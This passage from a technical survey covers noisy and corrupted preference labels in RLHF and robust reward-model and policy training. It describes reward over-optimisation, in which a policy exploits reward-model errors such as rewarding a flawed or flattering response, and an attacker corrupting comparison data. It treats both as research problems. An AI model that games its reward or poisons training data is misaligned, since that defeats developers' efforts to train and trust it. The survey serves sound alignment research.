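Flips move each preference probability towards 50%, but cannot reverse the preference while ε is below one half. With enough data and a flexible model, minimising the average loss reproduces $\tilde p$ rather than p, so the fitted reward gap is $\log(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p))$. Suppose the true gap is 2, which makes p 88%, and ε is 20%. Then $\tilde p$ is 73% and the fitted gap is 0.99. In the KL-penalised policy with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7 instead of 7.4.

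Larger gaps shrink by a larger factor, so the fitted rewards are guaranteed to preserve the true order only between responses that annotators compared directly. At ε = 20%, a true gap of 4 becomes a fitted gap of 1.32, and no fitted gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Suppose responses W, X, Y and Z have true rewards of 4, 3.8, 1.9 and 0, and annotators compare W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. The fitted gap between W and Z is 1.32. The fitted gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z are 0.95 each, which puts X about 1.9 above Z, so the model wrongly ranks X above W.

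Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the shrinkage on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels at random and trained two reward models. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved at 16% flips for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The formula predicts that the gap halves at 25% flips when it is small, and at about 20% when it is 2. Accuracy, which measures only how often the model ranks the preferred response higher, fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, so a developer who checks accuracy alone would probably miss the damage. At 50% flips the labels contain no information about quality, and the scores followed response length more closely instead, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.39.

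*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels for an 8-billion-parameter reward model with arbitrary ones. The model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons grouped by task. Its score fell least on safety and more on difficult chat and reasoning.

A learner who knows ε can undo the shrinkage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, recover the true gap Δ from the fitted gap $\tilde\Delta$ and build the correction into the loss:

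$$\Delta=\log\frac{e^{\tilde\Delta}-a}{1-a\,e^{\tilde\Delta}},\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

When ε = 20%, a is 0.25, and the first formula turns 0.99 back into 2. When a = 0, the loss is the ordinary loss. Nobody knows ε for a real dataset, so the researchers treat a as a setting to tune.

They tested the corrected loss by flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, and in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. Each reward model then picked the best of 20 responses from a language model, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the language model's default response. For Llama-3.2-3B on summaries with 40% flips, the pick won 77.5% of the time under the corrected loss and 69.1% under the ordinary one. On dialogue the rates were 72.6% and 69.7%. Label smoothing, which blends each label with its opposite,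 averaged a 75.7% win rate over all the Llama tests, compared with 75.5% for ordinary training.

### Systematic flips can reverse the order

The formula for $\tilde p$ also holds when each comparison has its own flip rate, and any rate above one half reverses the preference. Suppose annotators in a hurry flip 60% of the labels, but only in comparisons where the better response is the shorter one. A true preference of 88% then shows up as 42%, and the model learns to prefer the worse response. If a fifth of all comparisons have a shorter better response, the overall flip rate is only 12%. Preferences can also be reversed within a topic or for one annotator, for example if one person misreads the rating scale and labels all the comparisons about tax law.

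Correcting for the overall rate makes this case slightly worse. With ε set to 12%, the correction assumes that every preference was originally further from an even split, so it turns the observed 42% into 40%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison, using a logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is, and the current reward gap. When the estimated rate passes one half, training treats the rejected response as the better one. In a test with DPO, a rule based on the same kinds of features flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. The trained model identified the better response in 52% of test pairs under standard DPO, 48% under a correction for a uniform flip rate, and 71% under the comparison-specific correction. The test favours the last method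 because its noise model has the same form as the rule that flipped the labels, although the researchers restricted that model to the length features.

Wu also varied which pairs had their labels flipped, keeping the flip rate at 30%. Flipping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the learned signal and changed the small model's preference in 40% of pairs. Flipping those with the largest gaps changed it in 23%. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so tests with uniform random flips may understate the harm of a given error rate.

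### How noisy preference data are

Recent estimates vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched five public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
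| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody has individually confirmed these suspected errors. If nearly half of SHP's labels were really flipped, the dataset would contain almost no information about preferences, so much of that figure probably reflects comparisons that the classifier could not predict.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that more than 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF is inconsistent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators 63% of the time, and the 50 participants in Wu's study agreed with the published labels 56% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and both sides made independent errors at the same rate e, they would agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Agreement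 of 63% would then mean that each side is wrong about 25% of the time, but it could also occur without any errors if the comparisons have no right answer.

Language models tend to agree with each other more. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) replaced the model that had judged 2,400 legal answers with three others in turn. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of the resulting pairs and reversed in 1.2%. High agreement shows that the labels hardly depend on the choice of judge, but the judges may make the same mistakes.

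A person's preferences can also be unstable. After participants had chosen a response, Wu secretly swapped it for another and asked them to justify "their" choice. Participants noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. This suggests that many of the original choices reflected weak preferences, though it does not make those choices wrong.

### Error and disagreement

Two annotators can give opposite labels without either making a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal when it comes from personal beliefs and experience. Developers can reduce noise by addressing its causes. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its annotation instructions, all three annotators agreed on the correctness of 75% of responses, up from 61%.

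The labels alone often cannot distinguish flipped labels from real disagreement. An observed preference of 73% may come from a true preference of 88% with 20% of labels flipped, or from a real 73 to 27 split with no flips. In the second case, correcting for 20% flips exaggerates the majority's preference by raising the reward gap from 1 to about 2. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but their proof assumes that careful annotators would all agree on every comparison.

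Methods that delete suspicious labels can remove a minority's preferences from the data entirely. Suppose 60% of people prefer a direct answer and 40% prefer a gentle one. A reward model that fits this split has a loss of 0.51 on each majority label and 0.92 on each minority label, so dropping the 40% of labels with the highest loss removes every minority label. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares several cleaning methods, which delete or flip a label if a language model disagrees with it, if the reward gap is small, or if a committee of six reward models votes against it. All three tests can reject labels that reflect a sincere minority view.

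Trusted labels help only if the trust is justified. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that noisy labels alone generally cannot identify a separate flip rate for each item. It therefore uses a few clean labels and adjusts the estimated flip rates until the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar responses. However, one of its examples of noise is a choice between a practical reply and an empathetic one. The paper grants that neither quality always matters more, but still treats the practical reply as the true preference and counts a vote for empathy as a flip. The people who supply the clean labels therefore decide whose preferences the model learns.

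Some reward models preserve disagreement among annotators. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with several annotations per comparison, and trains on the share of annotators who chose each response rather than on the majority vote. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a distribution of quality ratings for each response. It treats a label as an error only if the annotator's ratings contradict their stated preference, for example when they rated the rejected response higher.

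Keeping every label also has a drawback. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that mixing opposite preferences taught the models to rely on irrelevant cues such as formatting. Written descriptions of what each comparison was meant to reward helped avoid such conflicts, because a direct answer can then count as good for one request and a gentle answer for another.

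### Worst-case reward estimation

Mandal and colleagues (ICML 2026) use a total variation set around the training comparisons to prepare a reward model for changed prompts. At each step, they draw a small batch, find the weights within distance ρ of equal weights that maximise its weighted average loss, and update the reward model with the weighted gradient.

In a batch of 16, each comparison starts with a weight of 6%. At ρ = 0.2, the comparison with the highest loss rises to 26%, the three with the lowest losses drop to zero, and a fourth loses a fifth of its weight. At ρ = 1, the worst comparison gets all the weight. The set allows labels to change as well as prompts, so a comparison with a flipped label and a high loss gains weight just as one with a difficult prompt does, which causes the harm described in the previous section.

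Worst-case weighting can also add to the shrinkage from random flips. Suppose the data consist of many labels for one comparison with a true gap of 2. Flips lower the observed preference from 88% to 73%, which shrinks the fitted gap to 0.99. With ρ = 0.1, the worst case lowers the preference further to 63% and the fitted gap to 0.53. In the earlier example, where people split 60 to 40, the same radius sets the gap to zero and so erases the majority's preference, whereas deleting badly fitting labels would erase the minority's.

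In the policy step, the current policy generates one response to each prompt in a batch. Each response's score is the robust reward model's output minus the KL penalty. The weights then shift towards the prompts with the lowest scores, though some of these scores are low only because the sampled response happened to be poor. For the theory, Mandal and colleagues use a natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In the experiments, they use PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and multiply its reward signals by the weights.

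They trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets, using two small language models as the base models. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench. The Gemma figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Gemma 2B, standard | Gemma 2B, ρ = 0.2 | Mistral 7B, standard | Mistral 7B, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.5% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
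| Difficult chat | 45.0% | 42.5% | 61.4% | 56.1% |
| Safety | 81.0% | 80.9% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Reasoning | 66.8% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 74.6% |
| Average | 72.3% | 72.9% | 79.3% | 78.8% |

Both models improved on reasoning and got worse on difficult chat. Gemma's loss on difficult chat is better established than its gain on reasoning, because the loss is about 3.5 times its standard error and the gain is 1.9 times. Gemma's average changed by less than its standard error. In a single run that the researchers describe in more detail, most of the reasoning gain came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Accuracy on the six programming languages changed much less.

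The radius ρ must be chosen carefully. At ρ = 0.1, Gemma averaged 72.7% and Mistral 77.6%, and Mistral's reasoning accuracy was down 5.5 points. At ρ = 0.4, the averages fell to 61.0% and 69.1%. Large radii also made training erratic. At ρ = 1, one Gemma run averaged 73.4%, but the mean over five runs was 46.4%.

On three other test sets, the robust Gemma model with ρ = 0.2 scored within a point of the standard one: 76.4% against 76.5% on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons, 82.4% against 83.3% on HHH Alignment (which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), and 72.9% against 72.7% on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. Differences of this size mean little, because two standard models that Mandal and colleagues trained on the same filtered data differed by 1.2 to 2.2 points on these sets.

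For the policy step, they trained Gemma on 5,000 examples and measured how often the policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. With ρ = 0.1 in both the reward model and the policy step, this share rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench, and stayed at 59.8% on Unified-Feedback. In a single run on RewardBench, it rose from 48.7% to 52.3%; reasoning rose by 10 points and safety fell by 0.7. These figures do not show which of the two robust steps helped, or whether the policy writes better responses.

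All of these tests use changed prompts. The training data contain natural label errors, but the researchers did not add flips or measure their effect on the method. The COMPAS results in the previous section suggest that flips could do more harm with this method than with averaging.

### A correction for each comparison

R3M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, is aimed directly at wrong labels. It adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the reward gap of each comparison and charges a penalty for using it:

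$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big],\qquad \Delta_i=r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i}).$$

A large correction explains a surprising label without changing the rewards. For a fixed reward model, the best correction is

$$\delta_i=\max\Big\{\log\Big(\frac1\lambda-1\Big)-\Delta_i,\ 0\Big\}.$$

Training alternates between applying this formula and taking an ordinary gradient step on the reward model, so the extra computation is negligible. The formula in effect limits the pull of any comparison on its reward gap to λ. In the earlier example with nine correct comparisons and one flipped, setting λ = 0.5 lowers the pull of the flipped label from 0.95 to 0.5, which raises the net pull in the right direction from 0.068 to 0.113.

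Capping a label's pull limits it but never removes it. Fujisawa and colleagues argue that, under a robust loss, a label's influence should shrink to zero as the label becomes less plausible. Wang and colleagues' corrected loss behaves this way. At ε = 20%, its pull peaks at one third when the gap is −0.69, then fades to zero as the gap falls further. Like the best-case formulation, it can therefore ignore a rare but genuine case.

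R3M assumes that only s of the n comparisons need a correction and that corrections and rewards are bounded. For a finite number of prompts and responses, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared reward error is at most a constant times (s + m)/n, where m is the number of prompt–response combinations. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, this bound does not shrink to zero as n grows. The theorem also uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, which makes every correction zero, so the guarantee also covers ordinary training. The evidence that R3M improves on ordinary training therefore comes from its experiments.

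The main experiments used three simulated robots and three kinds of flip. Stochastic flips are more common when two clips of behaviour are close in quality. Myopic flips come from judging a clip mostly by its final moments. Irrational flips affect the pairs in which one clip is most clearly better. The table gives the trained policy's reward at the highest noise level of each kind, as a share of the reward earned by a policy trained on the true reward. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training and the second is for R3M.

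| Kind of flip | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.65 |
| Myopic | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Irrational | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, flip type and noise level, although results varied widely between runs. Flipping the clearest quarter of the pairs made both methods fail. Wu found the opposite pattern for language, where flipping close pairs did more harm than flipping clear ones, possibly because Wu's dataset was fixed, while the robots gathered new data with policies trained on the damaged reward, which could compound an early error.

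Bukharin and colleagues also combined R3M with DPO and trained Llama-2 7B without adding flipped labels. The trained model's responses beat the starting model's in 64.1% of dialogues and 62.1% of summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for standard DPO. R3M applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude 3 agreed with those labels less often than with the rest. Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset. These shares depend on how strongly a label must conflict with the model before each method counts it as suspicious.

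### Which errors each method corrects

Reward-model training can also use similar examples to judge whether a label is plausible. SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues propose alongside their Cleanlab estimates, works with labels for single responses. It matches each labelled response to the model's predictions for similar responses, then drops a chosen share of the labels, starting with the hardest to match. This is close to the best-case formulation, except that similar responses help decide which labels to drop.

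The researchers flipped some training labels, then measured R², the share of variation in the unaltered test labels that the model explained. R² rose from 0.09 with ordinary training to 0.31 with the new method on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best older method reached 0.28, 0.46 and 0.75, so most of the gain does not depend on the new method's design.

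The table compares the methods by the errors they suit and the errors they can make worse.

| Method | Helps with | Can magnify or create |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Occasional random flips, since one label's pull is limited | Weaker preferences as random flips increase |
| Worst-case weights (Mandal and colleagues) | Difficult prompts that become more common | Flips that fit badly |
| Capped corrections (Bukharin and colleagues) | A small number of scattered flips | Neglect of rare but genuine cases |
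| Uniform flip rate (Wang and colleagues) | Random flips at a roughly known rate | Exaggerated majorities and reversed preferences |
| Separate flip rates (Xu and colleagues) | Flips that length or other features predict | Reversal of correct labels if the estimates are wrong |
| Selective matching (Pan and colleagues) | Flips that contradict similar examples | Loss of minority views |

Without outside information, none of these methods can correct a bias that most annotators share. Software can cause the same problem. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People discovered it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

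## Optimising a policy against a reward model that may be wrong

A reward model that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad policy, because training favours whatever responses score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. A few false labels on an unusual kind of response may therefore ruin the policy while barely changing the reward model's accuracy.

### How optimisation finds the errors

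Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response (true reward 0) 89.9% of the time, a good one (true reward 2) 10% of the time and a flawed one (true reward −4) 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores the ordinary and good responses correctly but gives the flawed one a 6. This mistake raises the reference policy's average score by only 0.01. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, and rescales the results to sum to one, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

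| β | Share of flawed responses | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 4.1% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 1.91 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 96.2% | 5.84 | −3.79 |

The true reward doubles at first, because training also makes the good response more likely, and then collapses as the policy shifts to the flawed one. The learned reward rises throughout, so the later fall in true reward is an example of over-optimisation.

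Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it in a setting where they could measure the "true" reward. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human annotators. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, simple curves fitted the large model's score well:

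$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n\text{ sampling},\qquad R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true score peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance, so in that experiment it worked much like stopping early.

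Choosing the response with the highest score favours responses whose scores are too high. Among 100 equally good responses whose scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is about 2.5 too high on average. If quality also varies, with the same normal spread as the errors, choosing from more responses still improves quality, because on average half of the top score's lead reflects a better response. Quality falls only if the errors are especially large among the highest scores, as with the flawed response in the table.

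### A set of reward functions

One defence is to let the ambiguity set hold reward functions instead of data distributions. The policy then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A learner that instead averages over the possible reward functions needs only the mean reward of each response, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. Expected-value optimisation therefore treats a well-tested response and a speculative one alike if their mean rewards are equal.

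Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, use about the simplest possible uncertainty set, an interval around each estimated reward. If the estimate for a response is $\hat r$ and the interval extends κ in each direction, the worst case is $\hat r-\kappa$, whatever the policy. The best policy is the ordinary solution with each probability multiplied by exp(−κ/β) and then rescaled, which in principle requires no retraining. If κ is the same for every response to a prompt, the policy doesn't change.

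The width of each interval depends on how the comparisons connect the responses. Ahmed and colleagues treat responses as points in a network and each comparison as a wire between two of them, so uncertainty behaves like electrical resistance. If A and B have 100 comparisons and B and C have 4, the resistance between A and C is 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26, nearly all of it from the link between B and C. In a small simulated world with uneven comparisons and extra randomness, the robust policy earned 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO and violated the safety constraint 73% less often. A test of a related reweighting on a small language model left preference accuracy at 58%, so it provides little evidence about whether the method improves responses.

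These intervals account for uncertainty from having too few comparisons, but not for errors in the labels. If someone had flipped a share of the labels, more data would only shrink the intervals around the wrong values.

### When the comparisons are corrupted

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, design a confidence set for corrupted comparisons. An attacker may change the labels, the recorded behaviour or both in up to a share ε of the comparisons. They call this Huber contamination, but their attacker inspects the data and replaces records, so it is closer to the strong contamination model. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and a task has H steps, with H = 1 for a single answer to a prompt.

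Their approach has three steps:

1. Fit a reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. The algorithm alternates between dropping the share ε of comparisons that fit worst and refitting the model to the rest.
2. Form a confidence set of all reward functions whose average log-likelihood on the data is at most ζ below that of the fitted model.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference policy, where the worst case ranges over the confidence set. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the set cannot say anything useful about a policy's absolute value.

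As in DORO, a best-case step comes before a worst-case step, but here the worst case is over reward functions rather than weights on the records.

For H = 1, the width of the set is

$$\zeta=6\,\varepsilon\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

where N is the number of comparisons and δ the accepted chance of failure. More data shrinks only the second term. With 100 features, a million comparisons, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the corruption term is 0.6 and the sampling term 0.003. A slack of 0.6 is very wide. A reward function that rates all responses equally has an average loss of 0.69, so it belongs to the set unless the fitted model's loss is below 0.09. The theory shows how the error grows with ε, but a developer would probably need a much narrower set in practice.

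The algorithm starts from one reward function in the set and uses an existing corruption-robust method to find a good policy for it. It then adjusts the reward function to reduce that policy's advantage over the reference, and repeats. The final policy is trained on the average of all the reward functions visited.

The harm from a given share of corrupted data depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a good policy would give. If such responses are rare in the data, an attacker can concentrate the false comparisons on them. Mandal and colleagues bound the gap between the learned policy and the target policy under three assumptions. The last two columns of the table show only the factor that depends on ε.

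| Assumption about coverage | Growth with ε | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data vary enough in every feature | $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$ | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| The data vary enough wherever the target policy's responses do | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus a limit on how much the target policy's average features rely on directions with little data | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |

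Full coverage gives the best rate and needs no confidence set, because the trimmed estimate is then close to the true reward. But it is the least realistic assumption, since it requires plenty of data even on features that no good response has. Under the second row's assumption, cutting corruption by a factor of 100 improves the bound only about threefold. The third row's bound is better partly because its algorithm also returns the policy's average features, which show directly how to adjust the reward. The second row's method has to estimate that adjustment from many noisy trials.

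The bounds also grow with d and H, and apply only when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues ran a preliminary simulation in a grid world and left fine-tuning language models to future work.

### A price for uncertainty

Instead of a set with a hard edge, the adversary can choose any distribution of rewards and pay for moving away from what the learner believes. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution p over the possible rewards of one response. The adversary picks another distribution Q and pays β per unit of KL divergence, so the response's effective reward is

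$$\tilde r=\inf_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p).$$

Let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Expanding the KL divergence from Q to $Q^*$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is zero when Q equals $Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

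$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expectation is $\exp(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, so the formula equals exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. For other distributions, this is an approximation when the uncertainty is small.

For example, at β = 0.5, a speculative response with μ = 2.0 and σ = 1.0 has an effective reward of 1.0, while a familiar one with μ = 1.6 and σ = 0.2 has an effective reward of 1.56. If both are equally likely under the reference policy, training on the means makes the speculative response 2.2 times as likely as the familiar one, whereas training on the effective rewards makes the familiar one 3.1 times as likely as the speculative one. Above β = 1.2, the speculative response has the higher effective reward because the penalty is too small to offset its higher mean.

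This calculation uses the same β for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues tie them for simplicity, but point out that the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, while the adversary's penalty reflects how much the developer distrusts the reward model. A developer with a poor reward model and a poor reference policy might want strong pessimism about the reward and a weak KL penalty on the policy.

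Pessimism does not follow from the mathematics alone, because Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version from a standard Bayesian view of reinforcement learning. In this version, uncertainty raises the reward to $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which would give the speculative response 3.0 and the familiar one 1.64. Optimism can make sense for a policy that is still gathering feedback, since trying the speculative response would show how good it is. With a fixed reward model, no new feedback would correct a score that was too high.

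### Ensembles and shared errors

A standard reward model gives a single score with no measure of uncertainty. Developers can train several models and use their disagreement as that measure. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested combining the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are related to the effective reward. As β grows, the penalty on the adversary becomes prohibitive and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the minimum. For normal distributions, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

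Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 3 and the other two score it −1. The mean score is 2.2 and the minimum is −1.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

At β = 0.25, the variance formula gives a reward far below the score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative standard error of 71% for five models and normally distributed scores.

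An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members make. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part shared by all, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and an independent part with standard deviation $\sigma_u$. Disagreement between K models reveals only $\sigma_u$, whereas the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{K}.$$

Adding models to an ensemble never reduces the error they all share. Suppose the familiar response's σ of 0.2 came from ensemble disagreement and the models also had a shared error with a standard deviation of 1. Counting both kinds of uncertainty would lower the response's effective reward from 1.56 to 0.56. If most annotators reward flattery, every model trained on their labels will probably reward it too, and the models' close agreement will make the flattering response look safe. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) similarly found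 in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it.

### Ensembles of policies in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but each policy it trains implies a reward. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into L separate subsets and train one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. They then score each response by the lowest reward that any of these policies implies. The resulting policy gives a response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, after a correction for each prompt.

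Leaving out that correction, suppose one member assigns three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The lower values for each response are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second response gains because both members assign it a reasonable probability.

A language model has too many possible responses to list them all for the rescaling, so the exact method draws a response from one member. It accepts the response with probability equal to the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, divided by the probability assigned by the member that produced it. In the example, the method accepts half of the draws. It needs more draws for prompts on which the members' probabilities differ more. Barla and colleagues got their main results with a faster approximation that combines the members one token at a time.

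Their theory depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy π*:

$$C^*=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The regret bound grows with the square root of C*/N. As in the bound of Luong and colleagues for logged decisions, the data need to cover only the responses that π* uses. For ordinary DPO, the quantity corresponding to C* is the maximum over all policies, so one response that appears once in a million draws raises it to a million, even if no sensible policy would choose that response. The new bound also contains the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it too large to be useful for a real language model, but the difference in coverage explains why pessimism might help.

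Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often each model's responses beat those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions with an automatic judge. DPO's win rate rose in the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. With enough members, the ensemble's win rate rose and then levelled off. At each method's best epoch, the ensemble won 76.1% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral 7B. Two other pessimistic versions of DPO reached 70.7% and 69.7% with Llama, and 82.8% and 72.4% with Mistral. Too many members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member had less data.

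The researchers did not add false labels, and taking a minimum could limit the harm from some false labels but worsen the harm from others. If a false label causes one member to give a bad response a high probability, it does little damage, because the other members' probabilities are still low. But if three members give a good response probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and the last figure comes from a false label, the combined policy almost never gives that response. Taking the minimum does not remove errors that appear in every subset, whether they favour bad responses or penalise good ones.

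### Doubt about the whole policy

Intervals and per-response penalties let the adversary lower every reward at once. That may be too pessimistic, because a single mistake in a reward model usually makes some responses look too good and others too bad.

AdvPO, from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, was an early method to use this for language models. It needs only one reward model. The final layer of that model computes a weighted sum of features, and the ambiguity set is an ellipsoid of plausible weights around the fitted ones, narrower in directions where the training comparisons vary more. Let $\hat w$ be the fitted weights, B the radius, M the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, and g the average difference in features between the policy's responses and a set of reference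 responses. The worst-case advantage is

$$\hat w\cdot g-B\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

The penalty applies to the average g, so uncertainties can cancel. If two equally likely responses differ from the reference by the same amount in opposite directions, g and the penalty are both zero, because no error in the weights could make both responses look too good. Penalising each response separately would have reduced both rewards. In the paper's experiments, AdvPO reduced over-optimisation on Anthropic's dialogue data and on TL;DR summaries. Its ellipsoid describes uncertainty only about the last layer, so it doesn't account for errors in the features themselves.

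Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the set by how well the learned reward tracks the true one. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the behaviour of the reference policy, and suppose their correlation there is c. The true reward can then be any function of the form

$$r=c\,\hat r+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;u,$$

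where u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with the learned reward $\hat r$. The adversary chooses u to be low wherever the new policy has increased its activity for reasons unrelated to $\hat r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst-case value is

$$c\,m-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2},$$

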